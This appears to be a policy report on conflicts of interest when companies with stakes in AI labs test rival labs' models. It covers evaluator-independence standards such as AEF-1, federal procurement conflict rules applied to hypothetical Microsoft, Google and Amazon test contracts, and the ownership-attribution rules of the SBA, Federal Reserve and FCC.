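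OpenAI's announcement has a section on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, the time people must leave between working for a lab and assessing it. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) considered the four organizations credible but objected that they would get less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reported that the pilot fell short of this promise. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI presents the programme as fulfilling commitments it made under the White House Accord. The assessments may therefore carry some weight with officials even though no agency ordered them.

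### How labs choose and pay their evaluators

The labs have worried more about leaks than about shareholdings. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) described talks in which Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish. According to its unnamed sources, the companies feared that evaluators' staff might carry secrets to rivals. The measures under discussion included having lab employees watch evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time.

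Such a ban would not cover Goodfire, because a shareholder's connection to a tester doesn't depend on where the tester's staff work. It might also do little about evaluators that assess one lab and then another. METR published its assessment of Anthropic on November 5, and OpenAI named METR as an assessor eleven days later.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also shows how much control a lab can have over an evaluator's report without owning any of the evaluator. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers could not see most of the reasons for METR's conclusions. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk freely and disclose that redactions had occurred.

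Anthropic has gone further than other labs in paying an evaluator directly. In September it chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Accenture was already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic conceded in its announcement that pooled or government money would be a better source of funding, but said neither existed yet. No shares are involved, but Accenture has a large business relationship to protect, so it would be a poor choice for an agency that wanted Claude tested.

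Personal ties have drawn complaints too. Some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading labs, according to Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*. One of her examples is a lead outside investigator of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The investigator is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR, which investigated the incident, replied that he joined after the work was finished, and it has said that it takes no funding from frontier labs. Labs and safety officials argue that the field has always been small, and that people who have worked at a lab are well placed to judge what its models can do. An agency that excluded all of them might have few capable testers left.

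### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal safety tests on the other's models, in what OpenAI (2025) called a first-of-its-kind joint evaluation. Neither owned part of the other or was working for the government. They were direct competitors, so this is the nearest real example of the case that the procurement rule on evaluators is meant to cover.

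OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The companies loosened some of the outer safeguards around their models so that the tests would measure the models themselves. Each then published its findings about the other's models.

The mixed results make crude bias unlikely. OpenAI found that the Claude models followed their developer's instructions well but were somewhat weaker than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks. On questions meant to provoke invented answers, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's own reasoning models answered more questions and got more of them wrong. Anthropic reported that o3 and o4-mini behaved at least as well as its own models overall, but it was concerned about how readily GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 went along with harmful requests.

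Two features of the exercise kept the companies in check. Each knew that the other was writing a report about it, so an unfair report might have brought one in return. The models were also on sale to the public, so anyone could try similar tests. A government test of an unreleased model would normally have neither feature. Two companies that expect to go on testing each other may also go easy on each other, and an outsider would find it hard to tell that from good results.

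Rivals' tests could also favor the lab that wrote them, even if everyone involved was honest. A lab writes its internal tests around the failures it has seen in its own models, and it has usually spent months training those failures away. Its models could therefore score well on these tests without being safer in general.

The arrangement also depended on goodwill. Around the time of the exercise, Anthropic accused OpenAI of breaking the terms of service and cut off OpenAI's ordinary commercial access to Claude, but said that access for safety testing would continue. In September 2026 Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the Grok models, suggested that American and Chinese labs could review one another's models. Curi reports that some thought this unlikely because the labs compete so fiercely.

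### What AEF-1 requires

The most detailed independence standard for this work is AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of organizations that test AI systems, issued it in December 2025. Transluce, one of OpenAI's four assessors, founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. METR and the biosecurity group SecureBio have also adopted AEF-1. These groups helped write or promote the conditions under which they themselves count as independent. In a procurement, that would raise a question of biased ground rules, although the field is so new that there may have been nobody else to write them.

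Section 2.2 of AEF-1, which Bak-Coleman quotes, requires that "the system provider did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". The system provider is the company whose AI is being tested. Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation, including any equity that a competitor of the system provider holds in the evaluator. A checklist at the end also covers staff who work for the provider or a direct competitor while doing the evaluation.

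If Anthropic still owns part of Goodfire, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake but would still let it test OpenAI's models. The same would have applied to Scale, given Meta's 49% stake, if it had tested a Google model under the standard. Reporting the stake is enough to satisfy AEF-1's equity provision, whereas a contracting officer would have to deal with a significant conflict.

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published in September 2026, is stricter on ownership. It would bar embedded evaluators that are "owned or governed by frontier AI companies" or that have other significant commercial business with them. This covers every frontier company, including rivals of the one under test. If any shareholding counts as ownership, the letter would exclude Goodfire for as long as Anthropic keeps its stake, but if only majority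 ownership counts, it would allow even Scale. The majority reading is probably more natural, and it would leave minority stakes to the letter's general demand that evaluators "disclose and mitigate" conflicts.

Accenture has a clearer problem under the letter because it uses Anthropic's Claude Code, and so has other business with the lab it evaluates. Anthropic announced Accenture's role on the day the letter came out.

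### Bak-Coleman's objections

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, published on November 28, Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) argued that many of the Forum's twelve member organizations grew with money from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk, and share staff and board members with one another and with the industry. People involved in the Forum responded by pointing him to AEF-1. In a second article, published five days after the first, he wrote that AEF-1 is 19 pages long, that about a third of its 39 references are to the Forum members' own work, and that it does not engage with the large literature on conflicts of interest in other fields.

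His best-supported complaint concerns time. The checklist covers staff who work for a lab during the evaluation, so it misses someone who left the lab last month or has a job offer from it. He gives actual cases:

- One of the evaluators in METR's assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The checklist answer on simultaneous employment was "No", which was accurate.
- A researcher who had recently left OpenAI worked on a METR report that evaluated OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention the earlier job.
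- A coauthor of Transluce's evaluation of GPT-4o had previously consulted for OpenAI, and OpenAI credits him as a contributor to its own safety report on that model.

By contrast, the scientific journal *PNAS* treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. The first case is less damaging than it looks, because Bak-Coleman's evidence for the job talks is METR's own list of disclosures, and no checklist question required METR to disclose them. Section 2.4's general duty to disclose relevant conflicts would arguably cover a job offer anyway. The gap is therefore mostly in the checklist, though that is the part a hurried evaluator is most likely to follow.

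On ownership, he points out that section 2.2 forbids control only by the company under test. OpenAI could control an evaluator of Anthropic without breaking that section, and vice versa. He is right about the text, and the omission is surprising in a standard for an industry with so few leading firms. A rival that controlled the tester could bias the result more easily than Anthropic probably could at Goodfire. But Goodfire is his only example, and it involves an investment with no sign of control. He would prefer something like the rule for American heart-disease guidelines, under which a panelist with ties to a competing manufacturer may join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

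He also argues that AEF-1 is too lenient about relatives, friends and colleagues, and that it lets donors to an evaluator keep their stakes in AI companies undisclosed. The point about donors is relevant to minority stakes generally. An evaluator may truthfully say that it takes no money from labs while relying on grants from someone whose wealth is partly in lab shares. That donor would lose money if the evaluator's report hurt the lab. Procurement rules would probably miss this too, unless the donor controlled the evaluator or an officer thought to ask about its funding.

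His remaining problem is that labs decide which evaluators get access next time, and no disclosure rule can solve it. An evaluator that expects to need access again has a reason to be lenient now, and it can't disclose a decision the lab hasn't yet made. The Forum's letter calls for protection against retaliation, including funding that would continue after an unflattering report. But a lab could choose another evaluator the following year without giving a reason.

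### Independence in *Frontier AI Auditing*

Several months before these arguments, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed a fuller set of safeguards. It defines an audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. An audit is broader than a model test because the auditor would also examine how the company stores its models and makes safety decisions. The paper's dozens of coauthors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which are three of OpenAI's four assessors, though according to the paper, authorship doesn't imply agreement with every claim.

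They want auditors to be "free from commercial or political influence", so they recommend mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, standard terms that stop companies shopping for a favourable auditor, and cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between labs and auditors. They also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

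| Text | Ties to the lab under test | Ties to a rival lab | Staff who move between labs and evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | No control by the lab; disclose other conflicts | Disclose equity held by the rival | Checklist covers work at the same time |
| AI Evaluator Forum's letter | No ownership, governance or other significant business | The same, if the rival is a frontier company | General duty to disclose and mitigate conflicts |
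| Brundage and colleagues | Disclose financial relationships; standard terms; new payment models | Disclose financial relationships | Cooling-off periods in both directions |

Cooling-off periods would deal with most of Bak-Coleman's employment cases, and mandatory disclosure would reveal any remaining stake in Goodfire. But the safeguards listed in the executive summary do not limit how much of an auditor a rival may own. The phrase about commercial influence might support such a limit, but an accreditation body would have to decide where to set it. Brundage and colleagues propose such a body, along with an "auditor of auditors" whose standards the government would approve.

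In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) suggested a common fund that would choose and pay assessors instead of the companies doing so. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they put at roughly $10 million to $50 million. That is well below the average of at least $200 million a year that Anthropic expects to invest in its arrangement with Accenture. They also warn that assessors' staff may hold shares in labs where they used to work, because employees often can't sell for some time after leaving. A fund would take the choice of assessor away from the lab, which answers much of the worry about future access. But Anthropic would still own part of Goodfire, so the fund would also need a rule about stakes.

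Brundage and colleagues also want governments to build audits into procurement, with stronger requirements for AI used in fields such as defence and health. If an agency required an audit before buying a lab's model, the lab would normally hire the auditor. Because the auditor would have no direct contract with the government, the agency might learn little about its owners from the ordinary conflict rules. To find out whether a rival lab held shares in the auditor, the agency would have to make this disclosure part of the audit requirement.

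## What would the rules say if Microsoft, Google or Amazon tested a rival lab's model?

Microsoft, Google and Amazon would each have a conflict of interest if the government hired them to test a rival lab's model. They sell competing models, and they own part of the lab or its rivals, or sell them computing. The conflict would not come from affiliation, because none of them is known to control the lab it would be testing.

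In each of the four hypothetical contracts below, an agency pays a company $5 million to test a lab's new model for hacking ability and safeguards, and officials will rely on the report when deciding whether to object to the model's release. The contracting officer has to find out whether the lab is the tester's affiliate, whether the two compete, and whether the tester has any other financial interest in the lab or one of its rivals.

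| Hypothetical contract | Affiliates? | Competitors? | Reasons to be harsh | Reasons to be lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft tests Claude | No | Yes | Its own models; about a quarter of OpenAI; a share of OpenAI's revenue | Anthropic shares; fees from selling Claude; Anthropic's spending on Azure |
| Google tests a GPT model | No | Yes | Gemini; 13.4% of Anthropic; Anthropic's spending on Google's computers | Few known |
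| Amazon tests Gemini | No | Yes | Its Nova models; 14.6% of Anthropic; a planned stake in OpenAI; both labs' computing contracts | Very few |
| A specialist cloud company tests its largest customer's model | No | No | None | Most of its revenue |

### Microsoft tests Claude

Anthropic is not Microsoft's affiliate. The shares Microsoft bought in November carry no vote, and nothing public suggests that its earlier shares let it control Anthropic. But the two companies compete in the area the test would cover, since Microsoft promotes its own security model as better than Anthropic's Mythos. Claude is not a bid, so the officer would probably rely on the general definition of a conflict and GAO's *Alion* decision about assessing competitors' products, rather than the rule on evaluators.

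Microsoft also has reasons to be lenient, because it earns fees from selling Claude and rents computing power to Anthropic. A report that kept Claude off the market would cost Microsoft some of those fees, and Anthropic might then order less computing power beyond its contractual minimum.

To compare these interests, the officer could estimate what a harsh report would be worth to Microsoft:

*Net exposure = (share of Anthropic × change in Anthropic's value) + (share of OpenAI × change in OpenAI's value) + (profit margin on computing × change in computing sales)*

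In this example, Microsoft's 25% stake in OpenAI is the only real figure, and the other numbers are invented. A harsh report on Anthropic's model cuts Anthropic's value by $40 billion and raises OpenAI's by $10 billion, because some customers switch and others wait. Microsoft owns 1% of Anthropic and makes a 40% profit on extra computing sales. In the first case, neither lab changes its orders. In the second, Anthropic cancels plans to buy $8 billion of computing above its minimum and OpenAI buys $1 billion more, so Microsoft loses a net $7 billion of sales.

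| Effect on Microsoft of a harsh report (illustrative) | Orders unchanged | Anthropic orders less |
|---|---|---|
| 25% of OpenAI × $10 billion gain | +$2.5 billion | +$2.5 billion |
| 1% of Anthropic × $40 billion loss | −$0.4 billion | −$0.4 billion |
| 40% margin × change in computing sales | $0 | −$2.8 billion |
| Net exposure | +$2.1 billion | −$0.7 billion |

Microsoft would therefore want a harsh report in the first case and a lenient one in the second. Its preference changes when the lost computing sales pass $5.25 billion. An officer couldn't tell from public filings which case applied, because that depends on how much computing Anthropic plans to buy above its minimum, but the officer could ask Microsoft. The calculation also leaves out Microsoft's own models, which would gain from a harsh report, and its fees from selling Claude, which would fall.

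Microsoft's opposing interests would roughly cancel out only if its forecasts were right, and even the smaller figure is 140 times the testing fee. The interests also belong to different parts of the company. The managers who sell Azure to Anthropic would probably prefer a mild report, while the team that builds Microsoft's models might welcome a harsh one, and an outsider couldn't tell which group had more influence on the testers. The definition of impaired objectivity proposed in the Federal Register in January 2025 has no exception for firms with opposing interests.

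### Google tests a GPT model

OpenAI is not Google's affiliate, and Google is not reported to own shares in it. The two compete directly, since Gemini and OpenAI's GPT models do similar work for largely the same customers.

Google's interest in Anthropic gives it another reason to be harsh. If a bad report moved customers from OpenAI to Anthropic, Google's stake would gain value, and Anthropic might rent more of Google's chips to serve those customers. The officer would find this case easier than Microsoft's because there is little doubt about which way Google would be biased.

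Google would have some reasons for restraint. Officials alarmed by the report might slow the release of all powerful models, including Gemini, and OpenAI might test Gemini in return. The officer should also ask whether OpenAI rents computing from Google, since that would give Google a customer to protect.

To test an unreleased model properly, Google would need information that OpenAI keeps secret. Under *FAR Overhaul*, the current text of the rules, a contractor that gets other companies' proprietary information while advising the government must sign agreements with those companies to protect the information and use it only for the contract. The contracting officer must obtain copies. These agreements would give OpenAI some protection against leaks, but they would not make Google's report fairer.

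### Amazon tests Gemini

Google is not Amazon's affiliate, and Amazon has no reported stake in it. If the officer asked only about ties to the company under test, Amazon could truthfully answer that it had none beyond ordinary competition. Amazon's Nova models compete with Google's Gemini, and the two companies also compete for cloud customers.

Amazon's largest interests are in two of Gemini's rivals. It owns part of Anthropic, has planned to invest in OpenAI and sells computing to both. Wealth Professional's *Anthropic files for IPO as AI giant nears $1T valuation* describes Amazon's cloud business as Anthropic's primary training and cloud partner. Customers who left Gemini would probably go to Claude or to a GPT model, and Amazon would gain either way once it completed the OpenAI investment. Amazon's interest in a test of Gemini hardly depends on uncertain forecasts, unlike Microsoft's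 interest in a test of Claude.

Amazon does have one indirect reason to want Google to do well. Google is Anthropic's other large outside shareholder, and it has promised Anthropic more money and many chips. If a report damaged Google badly enough to put those promises at risk, Amazon's Anthropic shares would lose value. But Google is so large that a single bad report on Gemini is very unlikely to threaten them.

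The officer should therefore ask about the tester's ties to both the lab and its rivals. For a test of Gemini, the officer should ask about Anthropic and OpenAI by name.

### A specialist cloud company tests its largest customer's model

If the agency avoided all three companies and hired a specialist cloud company, which rents out AI chips but builds no models and owns no shares in any lab, that company could still have a strong financial incentive to be lenient. In an invented example, the company has $2 billion in annual revenue, of which $1.2 billion comes from the lab whose model it will test. At a 20% margin, the lab's business earns it $240 million a year, or 48 times the testing fee.

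The officer can't rely on the competitor rule, because the cloud company and the lab don't compete. They aren't affiliates either. That leaves only the general definition of a conflict, and *L-3 Services* suggests that GAO would treat a supplier's hopes of future business as too remote to count as a conflict.

A closer precedent is GAO's *Greenleaf Construction Company, Inc* (2006). The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) had chosen a law firm owned by Frank Chapman to manage and sell its foreclosed houses in Ohio and Michigan. The firm's work included approving invoices from Lakeside Title, which handled the paperwork and money for house sales in Ohio, and reporting to HUD on Lakeside's performance. Chapman also owned Lakeside, so HUD required him to sell it.

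He did, and swore in an affidavit to HUD that he no longer had any ownership or control. HUD learned only during a lawsuit that the sale agreement entitled him to half of Lakeside's profits until the end of 2005, along with other payments linked to its income. When HUD objected, he and the buyer replaced those terms with a fixed price, payable weekly over 320 weeks, or about six years. The contracting officer decided that a fixed price removed the conflict.

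GAO disagreed, because Chapman's firm could affect Lakeside's income through its oversight, and the buyer might need that income to pay him. A HUD official made the same point at the hearing: "if the closing agent doesn't have any income, it can't pay its debts". The contracting officer admitted she didn't know where the buyer would get the money. GAO sustained the protest because she had not considered whether the payments were large enough to affect the firm's judgment, or whether HUD needed to take precautions.

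By the same reasoning, an officer couldn't dismiss the cloud company's conflict just because the lab owes it a fixed minimum payment. The officer would have to ask how large the payments were and whether a bad report could leave the lab unable to make them. That is unlikely for a lab with as much cash as Anthropic, but a real risk for a smaller lab that needs to raise money every year. *Greenleaf* doesn't settle whether such payments create a conflict, because GAO found only that HUD had failed to consider them. The cloud company would lose future orders long before the lab missed a payment, but the precedents probably don't count that more likely loss.

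The argument would be stronger against a chip maker that lends to its customer, as Broadcom does to Anthropic. Like Chapman, Broadcom would be judging a company whose income affects whether Broadcom gets paid. The comparison with Chapman would be much weaker for a chip maker paid on delivery.

*Greenleaf* also shows what an effective remedy looks like. Chapman first offered to suspend the payments and renounce them once his firm resumed work, but a new contracting officer told him this wasn't enough. Chapman then released the buyer from the rest of the price, and both men swore they had severed all financial ties. The officer also checked whether any of the firm's proposed staff held key roles at Lakeside. In GAO's *Greenleaf Construction Company, Inc* (2007), the rival bidder argued that HUD should have investigated whether money was still reaching Chapman in other ways, such as payments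 to his children. GAO rejected the argument because the officer had no information that cast doubt on the sworn documents.

Chapman gave up the payments to keep a contract his firm had bid $132 million for. The cloud company wouldn't give up $1.2 billion a year for a $5 million test, and Microsoft wouldn't sell a quarter of OpenAI for one. Ending the financial tie is realistic only if the tester's stake or loan is small, or if the testing contract is worth far more than $5 million.

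### What the contracting officer could do

Under the current rules, the contracting officer must award the contract to the apparent winner unless a conflict of interest cannot be avoided or mitigated. If a significant conflict seems likely, the officer must send a superior a written analysis before inviting bids, with a recommended remedy and draft wording for the solicitation. Officers must do this work even for small contracts. In November 2025 GAO sustained a protest by Castro & Company over a $1.8 million Federal Election Commission accounting contract because the agency had not adequately investigated or documented a possible conflict, according to Ward & Berry. Inside Government Contracts concludes that officers need to record their analysis as well as their conclusions.

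#### Avoiding the conflict

The 2025 proposal suggests writing the contract so that the work requires no subjective judgment. For a hacking test, government staff could choose the tasks, the tools, the number of attempts and the scoring method, and leave the contractor to run the test. But drawing out a model's abilities takes skill that is hard to reduce to instructions, and an agency that could write all the instructions itself might not need the contractor.

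The government could also limit the contractor's judgment by buying a list of flaws instead of an overall verdict. If Google reported that a certain prompt made a GPT model write working attack code, government staff could try the prompt themselves. They couldn't check Google's opinion that GPT is more dangerous than other models in the same way, because that opinion depends on how hard Google tried with each model. These contracts would suit Google and Amazon, whose motive would be to find too much, but not the specialist cloud company, because a lenient tester's main fault would be leaving flaws out.

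The proposal also suggests getting advice from more than one contractor. An agency could hire both Microsoft and Google to test Claude, since Microsoft has a larger stake in OpenAI than Google does, and Google has a larger stake in Anthropic. If Microsoft found a serious flaw that Google had missed, officials would know to look more closely. But both companies sell models that compete with Claude, and both would lose if the government slowed the release of powerful models generally, so their agreement would be weak evidence where those shared interests were involved.

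The officer could also exclude the company. That is probably the right choice for all four testers when officials can't check a single test. The proposal would require the officer to explain in writing why less restrictive methods would not protect the government, which would be easy if the agency had no staff able to repeat the test.

#### Limits on future work

An agency can let a contractor do the present job but bar it from certain later ones, which works when the hope of later work is what might bias the contractor. Thomson Reuters (2025) describes a Court of Federal Claims case in which a clause stopped a firm from supplying any services it recommended to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The court saw "no obvious incentive" for the firm to recommend its own services.

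If an agency hired Microsoft to test Claude and then planned to buy a security model, the agency could bar Microsoft from bidding. That would remove one small motive for bias, but it would not affect Microsoft's stake in OpenAI or its sales to other customers, which are worth far more.

A limit on the tester's private business might help the officer more. In one of the worked examples in the current rules, a contractor that helps a regulatory agency process licence applications should not act as a consultant to any applicant during the contract or for a reasonable period afterwards. Model releases in the United States need no formal licence, but the example is close enough to guide an officer who wanted to stop a tester from making new investments in labs or signing new computing contracts with them. Any such limit must end on a fixed date or after an identifiable event. A large cloud provider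 would almost certainly turn down the work rather than agree, and the clause would be useless for the specialist cloud company unless it also covered the company's existing customer.

#### Mitigation

A firewall would not help much, and the proposal says officers should not accept one as the only remedy when impaired objectivity creates a significant risk to the work. Having an independent firm do the judging is more promising. Microsoft could supply computers and engineers while a firm with no ties to any lab chose the attacks and graded the answers, as long as Microsoft had no say in either.

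If the company under contract has to do the judging itself, the agency can still make bias harder to hide:

- The tester keeps a record of every prompt, tool and score, and of the hours its staff spend on each model.
- Government staff repeat a sample of the tests, including some in which the model appeared safe.
- The lab can comment on a draft, which helps against a harsh tester but not a lenient one.

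A minimum number of testing hours would be useful in the specialist cloud company's contract, because the easiest way for a tester to be lenient is to do too little. A minimum wouldn't stop the tester from assigning weak staff, but it would give officials something to compare with other tests.

#### Accepting the risk, or waiving the rules

The officer could accept the risk only under the proposal. According to the Federal Register notice, existing case law requires the officer to determine that a conflict has been adequately mitigated. Under the proposal, the benefits of hiring the company would have to outweigh the risk, and the officer would also have to show that either mitigation had made the risk minimal or the agency had sufficient oversight.

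An agency that hires a tester because it lacks the machines and staff to do the work itself would have trouble showing that it oversees the tester sufficiently. The proposal also warns that hiring a contractor with "significant financial ties" to the industry could "jeopardize the mission", and that some agencies may find this risk unacceptable whatever precautions the contractor offers. All four testers described here have significant ties to the AI industry.

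The agency head, or a deputy no lower than the head of the contracting activity, can already waive the conflict-of-interest rules. A waiver might be reasonable in an emergency, for example if only Google had the equipment to test a dangerous GPT model within a week. The proposal would also require each waiver to explain why other methods would not work, and it would bar waivers that cover a whole class of contracts, so an agency couldn't approve a year of model tests in advance. A waiver makes the award lawful but doesn't reduce the bias, so officials would have to take that bias into account when reading the report.

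### What the tester would have to disclose

The current conflict rules contain no standard disclosure form, but some agencies have their own disclosure clauses. The Federal Register notice cites those of the Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Energy. In July, four US senators complained that the government-wide standards Congress ordered in 2022 were nearly two years overdue, and asked for a timetable (Peters, Grassley and colleagues, 2026).

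Under the 2025 proposal, a bidder would have to disclose relevant financial interests that it has, that it plans to have, or that it had in the previous twelve months. It would have to describe the nature and extent of each one and name the other companies involved. Microsoft's answer for a test of Claude should therefore include:

- its stake in OpenAI, its licence to OpenAI's technology and its share of OpenAI's revenue
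- OpenAI's $250 billion computing promise
- its shares in Anthropic, and Anthropic's minimum spending on Azure
- its fees from selling Claude
- its own models that compete with Claude, and any planned investment in either lab

The twelve-month limit matters mostly for a company that has sold its shares. A company that sold a large stake in a lab thirteen months ago would not have to mention it, even if the people running the test had worked with the lab for years.

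After the award, the five-day deadline for reporting new interests would also apply to changes in those already disclosed. For example, Microsoft would have to report an increase in Anthropic's minimum spending on Azure, and Amazon would have to report converting its notes into Anthropic shares during a test. The clause, read literally, might also cover every change in Anthropic's share price, because the value of a stake is part of its extent. An officer could avoid too many notices by requiring them only for larger changes, such as new contracts above $1 billion or changes of at least one percentage point in a shareholding.

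A contractor with a mitigation plan would also have to propose an update within 30 days of any significant change in ownership or management that affected the plan, and report any failure to follow it. The officer could end the contract if a newly reported conflict had no acceptable solution. By then, the contractor might have spent months with a rival's unreleased model, and the agency might have no test report. The proposed clauses don't require testing to stop while the officer decides, so an officer who wanted the power to pause it would have to write that into the contract.

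## How do rules in other fields count minority stakes and supplier ties?

Several federal agencies outside general procurement have rules on when a shareholding or supply contract ties two companies together. Most of them use percentages, whereas the Federal Acquisition Regulation uses only the word "control". The Small Business Administration (SBA), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) consider whether an investor has influence over a company. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), in its rule for auditors, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), in its rule for contractors, consider whether someone who judges a company can be impartial, which is closer to the problem of one AI lab testing another's model.

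### Blocks, vetoes and dependence in the small-business rule

The SBA adds a firm's size to that of its affiliates to decide whether the firm counts as small, which matters for contracts that agencies reserve for small businesses. Its rule, in eCFR's *How does SBA determine affiliation?*, was current in August 2026. It starts, like the Federal Acquisition Regulation, from the power to control, whether or not anyone uses it, and then goes into much more detail:

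- Large blocks: a shareholder has control if it owns half of the voting stock, or a block that is large compared with the others. If several shareholders own roughly equal blocks that together dwarf any other holding, the SBA presumes that each of them has control. They can rebut this.
- Vetoes: a minority shareholder that can block action by the board or the shareholders has "negative control". Vetoes over a merger, a sale of the company, bankruptcy or a new investor don't count, and neither do others that solely protect the shareholder's investment.
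- Options and convertible securities: the SBA treats them as already exercised, unless the conditions are speculative or the exercise is extremely unlikely. It does the same with an agreement in principle to merge, but not with an agreement to keep talking.
- Economic dependence: the SBA may presume that two firms have the same interests if one got at least 70% of its receipts from the other over three fiscal years. The dependent firm can reply that it is new, or that its contracts leave it free to sell the same things to other buyers.

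The SBA rule's passage on vetoes gives a sensible answer to a question the Federal Acquisition Regulation leaves open. It distinguishes vetoes that protect an investment from vetoes that interfere with running the company. A contracting officer could use the same distinction, though the rule wouldn't bind the officer on conflicts of interest.

Microsoft's stake in OpenAI comes close to counting as control under SBA rules. Microsoft holds 26.79%, the OpenAI Foundation 25.8% and SoftBank 11.66%, according to a shareholder list leaked in spring 2026. If all those shares had ordinary votes, the two largest blocks would be about equal and together far larger than any other, so the SBA would presume that each holder controlled OpenAI. Microsoft could rebut the presumption by citing the foundation's power to appoint the board. It might not need to, because the UK's competition authority found in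 2025 that Microsoft's votes mostly covered the usual protections for a financial investor, which the SBA disregards.

Google has no ordinary votes at Anthropic, and its veto over harmful changes to the charter is a protective one.

The 70% test would catch very few suppliers. OpenAI accounted for about 11% of Microsoft's revenue in the quarter to September 2026. Even a specialist cloud company that earned 60% of its revenue from one lab would be below the threshold, although its managers would surely be nervous about publishing a damaging report on that lab. The SBA set the figure to identify firms that are hardly separate businesses, but a supplier can lose its impartiality at a much lower share of revenue.

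### The Federal Reserve's sliding scale

A company that controls a bank comes under Federal Reserve supervision, so investors want to know how much of a bank they can own before that happens. The Federal Reserve used to decide much of this case by case. In 2020 it published a set of presumptions about control, and its *Control and Divestiture Proceedings* lists greater transparency as one of their purposes.

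The more of a company's votes an investor holds, the less business it can do with the company before the Federal Reserve presumes that the investor controls it. The table follows the text in CustomsMobile's *Control proceedings*, a copy of the regulation checked in February 2026. The 5% figure in the middle row also appears in the official Code of Federal Regulations (2021).

| Investor's voting shares | Business with the investor, as a share of the company's annual revenue or expenses | Examples of other triggers |
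|---|---|---|
| 5% or more | 10% or more | The investor's representatives fill a quarter of the board |
| 10% or more | 5% or more, or any business that is not on market terms | They fill more than a quarter of a committee that can bind the company |
| 15% or more | 2% or more | One of them chairs the board |

An investor with 5% of the votes also triggers the presumption if it has a "limiting contractual right", meaning one that significantly restricts the company's decisions. Examples are a say in hiring senior managers or in which lines of business the company may enter. Rights to be consulted periodically or to receive financial reports don't count. A director who worked for the investor at any time in the previous two years generally counts as its representative on the board, but a non-voting observer, like the one Microsoft had at OpenAI until July 2024, does not.

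The Federal Reserve also presumes control when an investor has a third or more of a company's total equity, whether or not the shares carry voting rights. It can count a loan as equity if the loan resembles equity, for example because it has an extremely long term or ranks behind the company's other debts.

If Microsoft's OpenAI shares counted as voting shares, Microsoft would easily be presumed to control OpenAI under the scale. Microsoft received $24.1 billion from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, which would be less than 2% of OpenAI's expenses only if OpenAI spent more than $1.2 trillion a year. Separately, banking law treats owning 25% of any class of voting shares as control outright, and Microsoft's stake is about that size.

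Google does more than enough business with Anthropic to trigger the presumption. Anthropic's minimum payments to Google average about $17 billion a year, which would be more than 5% of Anthropic's annual expenses unless those were above $330 billion. But the scale applies only to investors with voting shares, and Google has none. Google's 13.4% of the equity is also far below the one-third threshold, and Amazon would remain below it even if it converted all its notes.

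The equity test would have caught Meta's purchase of about 49% of Scale AI, even though the shares reportedly carried no votes.

### Broadcasters and the investors that supply their programmes

The FCC limits how many television and radio stations one owner may have, so it has to decide which investors count as owners. Like GAO, it calls this attribution. According to the FCC's *Multiple ownership* (2021), an investor counts if it holds at least 5% of a station's voting stock, or at least 20% if it is an investment company, insurer or bank trust department. Non-voting shares, loans and options generally don't count, and a convertible security doesn't count until its holder converts it.

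Taken alone, those rules leave an obvious gap. In 1999 the FCC noted that it generally ignored loans and non-voting shares of any size, "even those over 50%". It closed the gap with the equity/debt-plus rule, which counts an investor as an owner if it meets two conditions:

1. Its shares (voting or not) and its loans together exceed 33% of the station's total equity and debt.
2. It supplies more than 15% of the station's weekly programming hours, or it already counts as an owner of another outlet in the same market.

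The FCC calls an investor that supplies that much programming a "major program supplier".

A hypothetical station has $60 million of equity and $40 million of debt. A programme company owns a fifth of the equity in non-voting shares and has lent the station $25 million. Its interest is $37 million out of $100 million, or 37%. If it also fills a fifth of the station's schedule, the FCC counts it as an owner. Without the loan, its interest would be 12%, and the FCC would not count it as an owner however many programmes it supplied.

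The FCC treats the owner of one television station as having an interest in another in the same market, even without shares or loans, if the owner supplies more than 15% of the second station's weekly programming and sells the advertising in that programming. A similar rule covers radio. This is the closest legal parallel to SpaceX, which rents computing to its rival Anthropic. The parallel isn't exact, because a company that supplies a station's programming helps decide what the audience hears, while SpaceX doesn't decide what Claude does.

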